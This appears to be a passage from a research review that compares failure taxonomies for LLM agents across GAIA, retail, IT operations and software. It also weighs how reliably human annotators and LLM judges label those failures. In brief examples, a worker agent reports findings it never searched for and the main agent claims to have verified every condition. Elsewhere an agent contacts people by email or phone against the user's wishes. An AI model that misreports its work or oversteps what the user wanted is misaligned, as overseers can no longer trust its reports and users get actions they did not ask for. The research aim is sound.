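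Labels can also be too narrow. An error such as "counted a limitation period from the wrong event" could hardly occur on GAIA, so the label is no help in comparing GAIA with legal work. A sensible compromise is the broadest label that covers only failures with the same remedy.

### The argument that a GAIA taxonomy must have gaps

There is a reason to expect gaps in a taxonomy built on GAIA before anyone has read a legal trace:

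1. Open coding yields categories only for failures that annotators can see.
2. Annotators often study only the runs that the grader marked wrong.
3. GAIA's grader checks one short answer and nothing else.
4. Some failures leave the short answer correct, and some leave no sign in the trace.
5. A taxonomy built this way will therefore under-record those failures.

The failures annotators can identify depend partly on what the trace records. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, discarded failed runs in which the decisive evidence never entered the trace and the environment was at fault, for example because the search engine returned nothing. This makes sense in a study of agents' decisions, but it removes many failures caused by blocked sources, the largest cluster of GAIA failures in HarnessX. Wang and colleagues likewise limited their test set for automatic judges to errors that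 a reader could verify from the trace alone.

Omissions are especially hard to see this way. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' legal scenarios, an agent working on an antitrust case wrote that an expert report had not been provided. The agent had never contacted another agent that had the report. Its statement looks like a careful disclosure unless someone checks what the other agents had, which the researchers did using logs of each agent's environment.

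What annotators know also affects which failures they find. The software specialists who labelled TRAIL would notice a tool call repeated ten times in a legal trace, but could easily miss that the agent had relied on an overruled judgment.

Studies often examine only failed runs. Sashank's annotators and Barke and colleagues worked with failed runs, and UniACE applies its failure analysis only to unsuccessful ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, diagnoses only runs that establish less than 75% of the expected claims. Wang and colleagues labelled successful runs as well, and found errors in 1,890 of 2,790 runs. Their error rates for failed and successful runs imply that about 500 of those 1,890 ended in a correct answer, so someone who read only the failures would have missed more than a quarter of the runs with errors.

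In one of these runs, for example, the task was to find the title of an essay by a historian who met several conditions, including having given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A worker agent reported that Alexis Peri had given seven such talks, but the trace contains no searches by that worker, and several of the talks it listed were not clearly about the siege. The main agent accepted the report and wrote that it had verified every condition. The title it gave was correct, so a grader that checks only the answer would miss the error. *SearchAtlas* (2026), an analysis of search strategies, also found runs that reached the correct answer through prior knowledge instead of retrieved evidence.

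From these premises, one can predict which failures a GAIA taxonomy will under-record:

- Omissions, because an agent that has gathered what it needs for the short answer can ignore everything else without losing marks. In a contract review, the grader or annotator would need a list of what the agent should have found.
- Unsupported reasoning behind a correct answer, because the run never reaches annotators who study only failures. Even in failed runs, a labelling rule can hide it. SearchAuditor's annotators used "unsupported answer" only when no earlier mechanism explained the failure.
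- Misuse of authority, such as relying on a commentator's view against a higher court's ruling. A correct answer from a weak source gets full marks on GAIA. The questions also often name the source to use, so agents have fewer chances to choose badly.

These failures may still be recorded, because a failed run can contain an unsupported claim alongside the error that made it fail, and a careful annotator will record both. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that the failure mix generalises than to doubt the coverage. Misuse of authority is the most likely gap in coverage, because the design of the questions makes it rare in both failed and successful runs.

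### Objections to the argument

Two of the taxonomies don't depend on GAIA's grader. Deshpande and colleagues had annotators go through every model call and tool call in order, whether or not the run had succeeded, and Wang and colleagues also labelled all their runs. This largely answers the worry about unsupported reasoning, since both taxonomies have categories for it. Wang and colleagues' taxonomy also has one for using an incorrect or inapplicable source, which could include a repealed statute.

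Labelling every step doesn't remove the influence of the short answer. Wang and colleagues' annotators could see the correct answer while they worked, and they marked a judgment as an error only if it affected the agent's path to its answer. An agent that found the right figure but ignored a conflicting study could therefore pass without an error. Annotators also can't tell that an agent failed to open a source unless they know the source exists.

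A second objection is that few failures fit no category. Sashank's annotators chose "other" for about 10% of their labels. In *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of language models in Korean, only one of 5,808 wrong responses fitted none of the 13 failure types. But KLEAR's types are broad. The most common, with 2,425 responses, is recalling a specific fact or value incorrectly, which would cover a wrong date in a statute as well as a wrong boiling point.

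A small "other" category can also hide failures that were forced into categories they don't fit well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint. The paper says this "does not map cleanly" to any one MAST category and names the closest one, so someone who counted only the failures in "other" would record the case as covered. Barke and colleagues' taxonomy has nine categories and no "other", so every critical failure has to be assigned to one of the nine. An "other" category also can't include failures that nobody noticed. If an agent overlooks a contract and the annotator does too, the omission doesn't count against the taxonomy's coverage.

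The most serious objection is that many professional errors may be ordinary process errors under other names. A missed clause could be an omitted step, and an outdated statute could be a wrong source. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) groups agent failures from 27 papers on 19 benchmarks into six clusters, which suggests that much the same problems recur, although clusters this broad would recur in any case. Cemri and colleagues also provide some evidence about remedies. They tested an agent based on GPT-5 on 50 software repairs. It fixed 25 without any prompt to check its work, 30 when it reflected in its own words, 34 when it checked itself against MAST's general list of failures, and 35 with a list made from its own traces. The general list therefore brought nearly all the benefit of the tailored one. Each version was run only once, and MAST was partly based on software development, so the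 result may not extend to law.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the error. If an agent misses a change-of-control clause because it never opened the contract, a checklist requiring it to open every file would help, as it might on GAIA. If the agent read the clause but did not realise that selling the parent company counts as a change of control, it could complete the same checklist and still give the wrong advice.

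## Studies that apply one taxonomy to several domains

Several research teams have each used a single set of categories to label agents' failures in different kinds of work, including online retail, IT operations, web research and software. None included legal work, but their results are the best available evidence on whether a taxonomy from one domain covers the failures in another, and on how much the share of each failure type changes between domains.

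### AgentRx in retail, incident management and web research

Barke and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, published a separate failure mix for each domain in the February 2026 version of AgentRx. That version has 115 failed runs, against 170 in a later one:

- Retail: an agent based on GPT-4o handles orders, returns and product questions for a simulated customer, following a shop's written policy. It failed 29 times.
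- Incident management: Flash, a team of agents, works through a troubleshooting guide when a known fault recurs in a live computer system. The dataset has 42 of its failed runs.
- Web and file tasks: Magentic-One, a team of five specialised agents, browses websites, opens files and writes code. The dataset has 44 of its failed runs, and this is the domain most like GAIA.

Annotators developed the categories by open coding and froze the definitions once further runs produced nothing new. The table gives each category's percentage of the critical failures.

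| Critical failure | Retail | Incidents | Web and files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 24.1 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| Ignored instructions or the agreed plan | 10.3 | 23.8 | 18.2 |
| Misunderstood the user's goal | 24.1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Lacked information needed for the task | 27.6 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Blocked by a safety policy or access restriction | 0 | 0 | 20.5 |
| System failure, such as an unreachable service | 3.4 | 14.3 | 2.3 |
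| Invented, altered or dropped information | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Had no tool for the requested action | 6.9 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Malformed tool call | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |

From the top row down, the web tasks and incident management differ by 0.8, 5.6, 9.1, 19.0, 20.5, 12.0, 0.4, 6.8 and 0 points. These differences add up to 74.2, so the distance D is about 0.37. D is 0.47 between the web tasks and retail, and 0.43 between retail and incident management.

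With samples of these sizes, chance alone would produce an average D of about 0.21 between the web and incident runs and about 0.25 between the web and retail runs. The measured distances of 0.37 and 0.47 are well above those levels, so the failure mixes do differ, though probably by somewhat less than measured.

Two failure categories account for about half of the gap between the web tasks and each of the other domains. Access restrictions and safety policies stopped a fifth of the web runs and none of the others, since there is little reason for a shop's order system to block the shop's own agent. Missing information caused 28% of the retail failures and 19% of the incident failures but none of the web failures, probably because the web tasks are self-contained questions.

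Both differences come from the agent's working conditions, which are fairly easy to predict for a new domain. An agent that reviews contracts in a client's folder will seldom be blocked by a website, but its instructions will often be incomplete. In these two respects, its failures may look more like the retail agent's than the web agent's, even though it spends its time reading documents.

Of the large categories, misread tool output is the most consistent across domains. It is the most common failure in two domains and one run short of the most common in retail. In one retail example, the agent fetches a list of T-shirts and reports 11 available options, although the list shows a different number. This is much the same error as the misread museum page. But misread output was among the rarest labels in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, perhaps partly because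 that study is mainly about how agents communicate.

AgentRx does not isolate the effect of the domain. Each domain had its own agent system, and independent annotators labelled each one, so some of the difference between domains may come from the software or from different readings of the categories. The web runs also averaged 6.7 errors each, against 1.3 in retail and 1.2 in incident management, so annotators had more candidates for the critical failure. The shares do at least come from human labels rather than from the paper's LLM judge, which chose the same category as the annotators in at most about 60% of the runs in any domain.

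AgentRx also provides little evidence about coverage, because its nine categories came from these three domains and were bound to fit them reasonably well. Barke and colleagues say the categories generalise, but warn that "a taxonomy learned from existing benchmarks can inherit their blind spots" and recommend treating it as a starting point.

### MAST, from software teams to GAIA

A better test of coverage is to build a taxonomy in some domains and then apply it unchanged to others. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this with MAST in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, but they started largely with software and ended with GAIA, the reverse of the direction that matters here.

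The team read more than 150 traces from five multi-agent systems. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company and write programs from short descriptions. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing projects, and the AppWorld agents operate apps such as Gmail and Spotify. In this study, AG2 solved mathematics problems. Through open coding, the team identified 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares in the table come from a larger set of more than 200 traces, and an LLM judge labelled most of those traces.

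| Group | Failure modes and their shares of all failures |
|---|---|
| Specification issues (42%) | Repeating steps (17.1%); disobeying the task specification (11.0%); not recognising when to stop (9.8%); losing the conversation history (3.3%); disobeying the assigned role (0.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (37%) | Reasoning that does not match the action (14.0%); failing to ask for clarification (11.7%); drifting off the task (7.2%); restarting the conversation (2.3%); withholding information (1.7%); ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) |
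| Task verification (21%) | Stopping too early (7.8%); no check or an incomplete one (6.8%); an incorrect check (6.7%) |

When three annotators applied the first draft of these labels to the same five traces, their agreement was low (kappa 0.24). They rewrote, split and merged definitions until they agreed, then reached kappas of 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets of five traces.

MAST's software tasks are small examples of writing software from a specification. ChatDev wrote correct programs for a third of them, although the programs were familiar ones such as chess, Sudoku and noughts and crosses. In one case, the user asked for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day. ChatDev wrote a program with a short, fixed list of words. The researchers then specified that the program should have no fixed word bank and should pick a new word at random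 each day. ChatDev still used a fixed list and introduced new errors.

In another case, ChatDev's reviewing agent approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. The reviewer had checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the game followed the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a further check against the task's aims, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

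Both cases fit the list of eight failure modes from GAIA. The Wordle program misses a requirement, and the chess reviewer omitted a step. ChatDev ran on GPT-4o, so current agents would probably write both games correctly, but the same two failures could easily occur with a longer specification for a less familiar program.

To test MAST on new material, Cemri and colleagues applied the unchanged taxonomy to traces of Magentic-One on GAIA and of another system, OpenManus, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They got a kappa of 0.79 and conclude that MAST generalises well to settings other than those used to develop it.

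This result shows that the definitions stay clear on unfamiliar traces, but kappa does not measure whether the 14 modes cover the failures in those traces. Suppose a web page comes back empty and the agent gives up. Two annotators could agree that the agent stopped too early, or agree that none of the modes applies. Kappa would be high in both cases, but neither set of labels would record that the page was empty.

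Comparing the two lists suggests that MAST has gaps on GAIA. Its modes include clear counterparts for missed requirements, omitted steps and losing track of the task, but not for blocked sources, wrong sources or misread evidence, which was AgentRx's most consistent category. MAST's developers don't claim it is complete, and they deliberately left out inefficiency. In one trace, for example, two agents spent ten rounds fetching ten songs one at a time when a single request would have been enough.

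### MAST in IT operations

IBM has since applied MAST to a kind of work that was not used to develop it. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled 310 traces of an agent that investigates outages in computer systems. Several of MAST's creators co-wrote the article, so this is not an independent test.

The agent ran on three models in the same domain, and its failures differed considerably between them. It showed 2.6 failure modes per failed run with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. It lost the conversation history in none of its traces with Gemini 3 Flash, 7% with Kimi K2 and 24% with GPT-OSS-120B.

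The study also shows that the harm done by a failure mode can vary by domain. Repeating steps was the most common failure in the original MAST data, but it appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs on IT operations. Someone investigating an outage has to query the same measurement again to see whether a repair has worked. Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself less in the runs it failed, perhaps because it sometimes stopped investigating too soon. In legal work, rereading a contract after finding an amendment would be similarly useful.

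Incorrect checks seem more damaging. They were 52% more common in Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. Typically, the agent declared the problem solved without confirming it. However, the article calls incorrect verification fatal in one place and recoverable in another.

Sebin and colleagues do not report how many failures fitted none of the 14 modes, so coverage is unknown here too. Their emphasis also differs from AgentRx's results on similar work, where misread tool output was the most common of the incident failures. The studies used different agents and models, but the choice of taxonomy probably contributes to the difference too. If an agent misreads a graph and then announces that the service has recovered, an AgentRx annotator could label the failure as misread tool output, while a MAST annotator would have to choose a label such as incorrect check.

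### Failures that MAST cannot express

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, tried to measure how much MAST leaves out. They collected 397 failures described in research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. Each record, or episode, describes a single fault. The team built its own taxonomy of 65 failure types from these records and compared it with MAST in two ways:

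1. They decided for each of the 65 types whether any MAST mode corresponds to it, and counted the records in types that have no counterpart. These made up 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the literature records.
2. They drew 50 episodes at random and judged each one individually. They found that MAST could not express 39 of them. According to the type-by-type mapping, the number for the same 50 episodes should have been 33.

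The two methods gave the same result for 36 of the 50 episodes. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.78 × 0.66 + 0.22 × 0.34, or about 0.59, so kappa is only about 0.32. The totals imply that ten episodes belonged to a type with a MAST counterpart but did not fit MAST when someone examined them, and that four fit MAST although their type had no counterpart. Matching categories by their definitions is therefore a rough guide to whether actual failures fit, and in this sample it overstated MAST's coverage.

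Part of the gap arises because MAST describes the conduct of agents that work together, while the most common type on GitHub, at 26% of the episodes, is the failure of an external tool or API. Outside causes can't explain the whole gap, however. Li and colleagues attribute 578 GitHub episodes wholly or partly to causes outside the agent. Even if all of those were among the roughly 750 episodes without a counterpart, at least 170 or so would still be failures of the agent itself.

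Li and colleagues stress that their comparison shows what MAST can express under the mapping they chose, not which taxonomy is better for diagnosis. They were also comparing MAST with their own taxonomy, which has more than four times as many labels. All 14 MAST modes have counterparts in the larger taxonomy, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

These percentages should not be applied to a taxonomy built on GAIA, because the GAIA list includes blocked sources, which would cover many of the tool and API failures that MAST misses. Still, the 63% shows that a taxonomy can pass a test of agreement on new benchmarks and lack categories for most of the failures that developers report.

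The mix of failures also depends on where researchers look. External tool failures made up 26% of the GitHub episodes but under 3% of the literature records, while planning failures made up under 1% of the GitHub episodes but 8% of the literature records. A developer is more likely to report a crashed tool than a mediocre plan. Li and colleagues therefore do not treat either set of shares as an estimate of how often agents fail in each way.

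To test the coverage of their own taxonomy, they froze it, searched for papers published from July 2025 to September 2026, and found 12 suitable ones with 69 failures. Of these failures, 68 fitted an existing type. The exception was "context collapse", which they suggest as a possible new type. The result is encouraging, but the taxonomy's general codes, which cover failures whose source is clear but whose exact mechanism is not, make a fit easier. One such code covers 6.4% of the GitHub episodes. The new papers also came from the same search for agent failures, so they were unlikely to contain much legal work.

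A failed tool call may mean that the agent invented an argument, or that it sent a valid request to a service that was down. In a sample of 50 episodes, 17 had a visible fix. Ten of those 17 failures had an outside cause, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The agent caused the other seven, of which developers fixed four in the agent and three by changing settings, the surrounding software or documentation. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the label "failed tool call" is too broad to predict the fix, even within one domain.

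### The case for a general taxonomy

*Beyond the Leaderboard* argues for general taxonomies on the grounds that teams working on different tasks keep producing similar lists of failures. The review merges more than 60 named failure categories into six clusters: faulty tool calls, planning failures, deterioration over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety failures and flawed measurement. It treats agreement between unrelated groups of annotators as better evidence than consistency within any one group.

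Some of the mechanisms it describes look general. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark of holiday planning, GPT-4 met individual constraints fairly often but met all of them in only 0.6% of its plans. Later systems that checked plans with formal verification software reached about 65%. A legal memo with 30 criteria and a program with 30 requirements have a similar structure, so an agent could usually meet any one criterion and still rarely meet all of them.

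The agreement between taxonomies is weaker than it appears because the matching is loose and the taxonomies are not fully independent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* matches MAST's three groups to its own clusters for coordination and flawed measurement. But the measurement cluster covers defects in benchmarks, such as leaked answers and weak tests, while all of MAST's modes are failures of agents. As an example of overlap, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action, categories that draw partly on MAST. The review's table of results also includes no benchmark of legal work or literature review.

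Large studies of traces provide more direct evidence. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analyses around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks, which cover customer service, tool calls and simulated household tasks. It sorts failures into three categories: acting and planning, monitoring progress, and evaluating the outcome. It finds that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, though some recurrence is almost guaranteed with only three categories. The link between these patterns and particular skills, such as keeping track of the state of a task or following a policy, is more interesting.

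Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces by hand. They come from three models working on ten tasks with files, text extraction, spreadsheet data and databases. Every run had the same 29 tools and the same limit of 20 rounds, so differences in the harness cannot explain the results. Four patterns recurred across models and tasks:

- The agent acts before looking, for example by guessing how a database is organised.
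- It replaces something it cannot find with a plausible substitute.
- Irrelevant data distracts it.
- Its work becomes unreliable under load, with malformed tool calls or endless repetition.

Roig identified patterns in one model's traces and then looked for them in the next model's, which may have made recurrence easier to find. Even so, the tasks are close to the file and data questions in GAIA, and acting before looking is a version of the omitted step seen in GAIA. The study is good evidence that such failures recur across small tasks that share a harness. But a spreadsheet query has one right answer, so the study does not show what happens when an agent must produce a long document.

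In several of these studies, agents that lacked information they needed guessed or carried on instead of asking, a pattern missing from the list of eight GAIA failure modes. MAST's mode for failing to ask for clarification made up 12% of its failures. Roig's agents substituted plausible entities for missing ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes NoisyToolBench, a test with incomplete instructions, where models tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them. Missing information was also AgentRx's largest category in retail, but that category is broader because it covers any run that could not succeed for lack of information.

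GAIA could hardly have revealed that agents guess when they should ask, since its questions leave little unstated and nobody is available to answer an agent's questions. The "unsupported claim" category covers a guess stated as fact, but the remedy here is different because the agent needs to ask the client rather than search harder. Legal instructions and software specifications often leave things unstated, so failing to ask may be the most important general failure that a GAIA taxonomy lacks.

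### How far the model and harness change the mix

Even if the same failure categories recur across domains, their shares can vary widely. *UniACE* tests models in the same harness on seven benchmarks, although GAIA is not among them. It sorts failures into six categories. Three concern the agent's decisions: unreadable output, faulty tool calls and poor reasoning. The other three are running out of steps, context space or time. The breakdown by benchmark shows different weaknesses in different domains, and *UniACE* concludes that the mix of failures depends on the task as well as the model, which counts against a single general failure mix.

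The choice of model also has a large effect on which failures occur. Poor reasoning accounted for 71.6% of the failure labels for Qwen3-235B, but only 31.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose most common failure was unreadable output. This 39.8-point difference in one category puts D between the two models at 0.40 or more, whatever the other shares are. That is about as large as the distance between web tasks and incident management in AgentRx. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different categories and counting rules, but a distance of this size between two domains is weak evidence that the domains themselves differ if the models also differed.

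Changing the harness can remove a failure altogether. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the current headmistress of the school that a football coach had attended:

1. In the benchmark's original harness, the agent made three searches. The results included a passage about the coach, Emma Hayes, but not the name of her school.
2. The agent then answered "I do not know", with 17 of its 20 steps unused. Its instructions had offered that sentence as an acceptable answer, and the harness treated any plain text as the end of the run.
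3. In the UniACE harness, the agent could finish only by calling a special tool. It kept searching and found the right name, Sarah Creasey, in five steps.

The model, the question and the search tools were the same. An annotator who saw only the first trace would reasonably say that the agent stopped too early, and might attribute this to the model. The harnesses differed in several other ways, including how they stored earlier results and whether they showed examples of longer searches, so the rule for ending a run may not fully explain the difference.

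The material an agent can reach also matters. On the web search part of the same benchmark, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% when UniACE gave it saved copies of the relevant pages. Blocked, outdated and cluttered pages explain some of the difference, but the saved copies were also shorter and cleaner, so access doesn't explain all of the gain. The result still suggests that failures to reach a source will matter less when an agent works from a fixed set of documents, as in many contract reviews.

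### No direct test across the three professions

The most direct test would take a taxonomy built on GAIA, freeze it, and apply it to legal work, literature review and software written from specifications. It would use the same models and harness throughout, and give annotators an option for failures that fit no category. A search of papers published since September 2025 found no such study. The nearest ones each lack something important:

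| Study | Where the categories came from | Where the team applied them | Closest match to the three professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues | Retail, incident management and web tasks | The same three domains | None |
| Cemri and colleagues | Software, apps and mathematics | GAIA and MMLU | Small programs from short descriptions |
| Sebin and colleagues | MAST | IT operations | None |
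| Li and colleagues | Research papers and GitHub | Later research papers | No breakdown by profession |
| *UniACE* | Earlier benchmarks and its own traces | Seven benchmarks | Coding and research tasks |

UniACE comes closest to testing whether failure patterns recur across domains, because it applies one taxonomy and one harness to tasks that include both coding and research. But its category for poor reasoning covers any valid action that does not make sense given the goal, so a misread study and a badly designed program could both fall into it. Its coding and research tasks come from a benchmark that grades work from 1 to 5, and UniACE analyses only the runs that score below 3. If a research report left out an important study but still scored 3, nobody would label the omission.

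*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) argues that each domain needs its own taxonomy, and suggests invented citations and incomplete coverage of the literature as categories for research agents. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) has such a taxonomy, with 45 failure patterns for agents that carry out research. Specialised taxonomies can include failures that rarely occur on GAIA, but comparing them with GAIA requires matching their categories to those used for GAIA. Li and colleagues' check of 50 episodes suggests that these matches need testing on actual failures, because similar definitions can be misleading.

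## How reliably failures can be labelled and compared

Even if a study applied the same fixed taxonomy to GAIA and legal work, its results would depend on the people or language models that assign the labels. The proportions of each type of failure could differ between the two because the labellers settled doubtful cases differently, counted different errors or studied different agents. Some of these effects are as large as the differences between domains in AgentRx.

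### Failures that fit two categories

An agent that settles on an answer early has usually also skipped a check, so an annotator could call the failure a premature commitment or an omitted step. Suppose analysts look for these two failure modes in ten failed contract reviews and give each run the first label that fits:

| Evidence in the trace | Runs | Label if "omitted step" comes first | Label if "premature commitment" comes first |
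|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step only | 3 | Omitted step | Omitted step |
| Premature commitment only | 2 | Premature commitment | Premature commitment |
| Both | 5 | Omitted step | Premature commitment |
| Resulting mix | 10 | 8 omitted steps, 2 premature commitments | 3 omitted steps, 7 premature commitments |

The distance D between the two mixes is 0.50, although the runs and the evidence are identical. The largest distance between two domains in AgentRx was 0.47. If one team labelled GAIA runs in one order and another team labelled contract reviews in the other order, they could report a large difference between the domains even if agents fail in the same way in both.

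Annotators' habits can cause this effect even without a written order. In one incident-management run, Barke and colleagues recorded both a failed database connection and a syntax error in the query. They labelled the run a system failure, but another team could have labelled it a malformed tool call.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured the order effect on real data. These were not agent runs. Twelve models solved mathematics word problems in eleven languages, each in a single response without tools. The labelling then took two steps:

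1. A judge, always Claude Sonnet 5, received the problem, the correct answer and the model's solution. For each failure category, it quoted evidence from the solution or wrote "none".
2. A program went through the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one that had evidence.

The main categories were "compositional collapse", where the model identifies a necessary part of the problem but then drops or misuses it, and "reasoning drift", where the early steps are right but a later error makes the rest wrong. A model that calculates a quantity correctly and then fails to subtract it fits both categories.

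Of 2,316 solutions, 1,546 were wrong, and 50.1% of those had evidence for more than one failure category. Nearly all the overlap was between collapse and drift. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common in eleven when the program tested for drift first. Across the six testing orders that could change the result, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, so D between the orders that gave these two extremes is at least 0.50.

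The order of the tests did not affect coverage, since the same 8.5% of failures had no evidence for any specific category each time. Overlap between categories is therefore a much bigger problem for claims about the failure mix than for claims about coverage.

All the problems came from eight school mathematics templates, and Beesetty presents the wider lesson as a hypothesis for other taxonomies. Overlap was also less common in the more accurate models, at 38.7% for the eight that solved at least a tenth of the problems. But an agent's trace is usually much longer than a mathematics solution and often contains several errors, so overlap could easily be as common in agent runs.

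### Why people and judges disagree

Native speakers of the eleven languages also checked 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse (kappa 0.093). These are the counts for the 142 answers that the native speakers considered wrong:

| | People: collapse | People: not collapse |
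|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The judge and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142, or 51%, and chance alone would have produced 46%.

People could apply the category consistently, so the problem lay with the judge or its instructions. Beesetty tested whether the category was too vague to apply by having a second set of native speakers label the same 142 answers. They gave a definite label to 121 and agreed fairly well with the first set (kappa 0.659). On the same answers, neither set's kappa with the judge was above 0.094.

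The low agreement was mostly due to the instructions. When Sonnet 5 received the wording that the native speakers had used, its kappa with the second set of native speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers with definite labels from everyone. The original instructions defined collapse more broadly and gave no example. They also asked for evidence of every category in every solution, and told the judge to work from the reference answer. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. The two sets of native speakers had also seen the same example, which may have brought their labels closer together.

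Sonnet 5's labels under its two sets of instructions agreed only weakly (kappa 0.197). Two research teams could therefore use the same judge model and category names and still report incompatible mixes of failures.

Some of the disagreement came from faulty problems. One problem asked what percentage of a group of puppies had spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted. The reference answer was 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. This problem and a second one with the same fault had 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions in total. The judge labelled 27 of them as collapse, while the two sets of native speakers labelled 4 and 8. Overall, the judge used the label 1.81 times as often as the first set of native speakers. Without the round that contained these two problems, the ratio was 1.17.

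A legal benchmark with an outdated reference answer could mislead in the same way. An agent that correctly applied the current statute would be marked wrong, and a judge that relied on the reference answer could then report that the agent had misread a source. If such errors in the reference answers are more common in legal benchmarks than in GAIA, which was carefully checked for ambiguity, they will look like a difference in how agents fail.

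### How well LLM judges label agent runs

Annotators for AgentRx spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run, a total of 42.7 hours for 115 runs, so studies with thousands of runs use an LLM judge for most of the labelling.

In 2025, LLM judges were bad at labelling agents' errors. Deshpande and colleagues asked eight models to find and label the errors in the TRAIL traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a joint accuracy of 18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines joint accuracy as the fraction of a judge's predicted errors that match a human annotation in both location and category. Gemini's accuracy on location alone was 55% on GAIA and 24% on SWE-bench.

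The gap in judges' scores between GAIA and SWE-bench matters as much as the low scores. The average SWE-bench trace was about 617,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), more than twice the GAIA average, and three of the eight judges could not process the SWE-bench traces. Judges generally did worse on longer traces. A judge may therefore label failures less accurately in one domain than in another just because the traces there are longer.

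Judges also detect some categories far better than others. Deshpande and colleagues report an F1 score for each category, from 0 to 1 (best), which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 for drifting from the goal, but nearly every judge scored zero for forgetting or losing track of context. Suppose that lost threads cause 30 of every 100 failures in two domains, and that a judge recognises 80% of them in the short traces of one domain but only 20% in the long traces of the other. It would report 24 in the first and 6 in the second. If the judge spread the missed cases over other categories and labelled everything else correctly, D would be 0.18 even though the two mixes were identical.

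Even human labels are less certain than they look. When reviewers checked a sample of the TRAIL annotations, they changed 5.3% of the GAIA spans and 5.6% of the SWE-bench spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But most spans contain no error, and those are easy to agree on. If the sample was typical, the reviewers made about one change for every seven GAIA spans with an error, and nearly one for every three on SWE-bench. They were also correcting existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

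Newer systems are better at finding the faulty step, at least in coding. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step in 55.9% of failed coding runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier method, taken from TRAIL. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports F1 scores of 46% to 48% for three leading models that searched coding traces for the steps behind a failure. The *TrajAudit* system explained the failure correctly in only 45.9% of runs with Gemini, and in 52.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found the step less often. A failure's label depends on the explanation, so finding the step more often does not guarantee a more accurate breakdown of failures by type.

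Asking the same judge many times does not reliably identify the critical step in a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) compares its method with a simpler one that prompts a model 40 times and takes the majority vote, which identified the critical step in under 30% of runs. TrajDebug's prediction fell within five steps of the annotated one in 72.8% of runs. This would help a developer who reads the surrounding steps, but the prediction may still point to the wrong error.

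A judge should also beat simple guesses. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 143 TRAIL traces, and it never chose the exact step, whereas always choosing the middle step would have been right in 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the SWE-bench traces. GPT-4o is older than most of the judges in the original TRAIL tests, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but the same comparison is useful for any judge.

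The table gives the same kind of comparison for AgentRx, where GPT-5 was the judge. The second column shows how often a judge would be right if it always chose the domain's most common category. The last column shows the best results when the judge also had aids such as a list of broken rules or a checklist of questions about each category.

| Domain | Always choosing the most common category | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with AgentRx's aids |
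|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 27.6% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Incident management | 33.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Web and files | 34.1% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

On web and file tasks, which are most like GAIA, the judge scored barely higher than the constant guess, even with the aids. It did much better on incident management, where a typical run had only three steps. In retail, adding invented examples of each category raised its best score to 46.0%, which fits Beesetty's finding that instructions matter.

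Wrong labels can partly cancel out, so the share of failures a judge assigns to each category may be more accurate than its individual labels. This is less likely when the judge favours one category, as in Beesetty's study, where only the judge applied the label "collapse" in 56 of the 70 disagreements.

### Which failure to count

A study can count every error in a run, only the first error, or only the critical failure, and each choice gives a different mix of errors. Barke and colleagues marked 22 errors in one web run, where the task was to find an arrival time on a particular date. The web agent failed ten times to get the information it was told to find, and the coordinating agent then tried twelve times to make contact by email or phone, which the user didn't want. They chose the first error as the critical failure.

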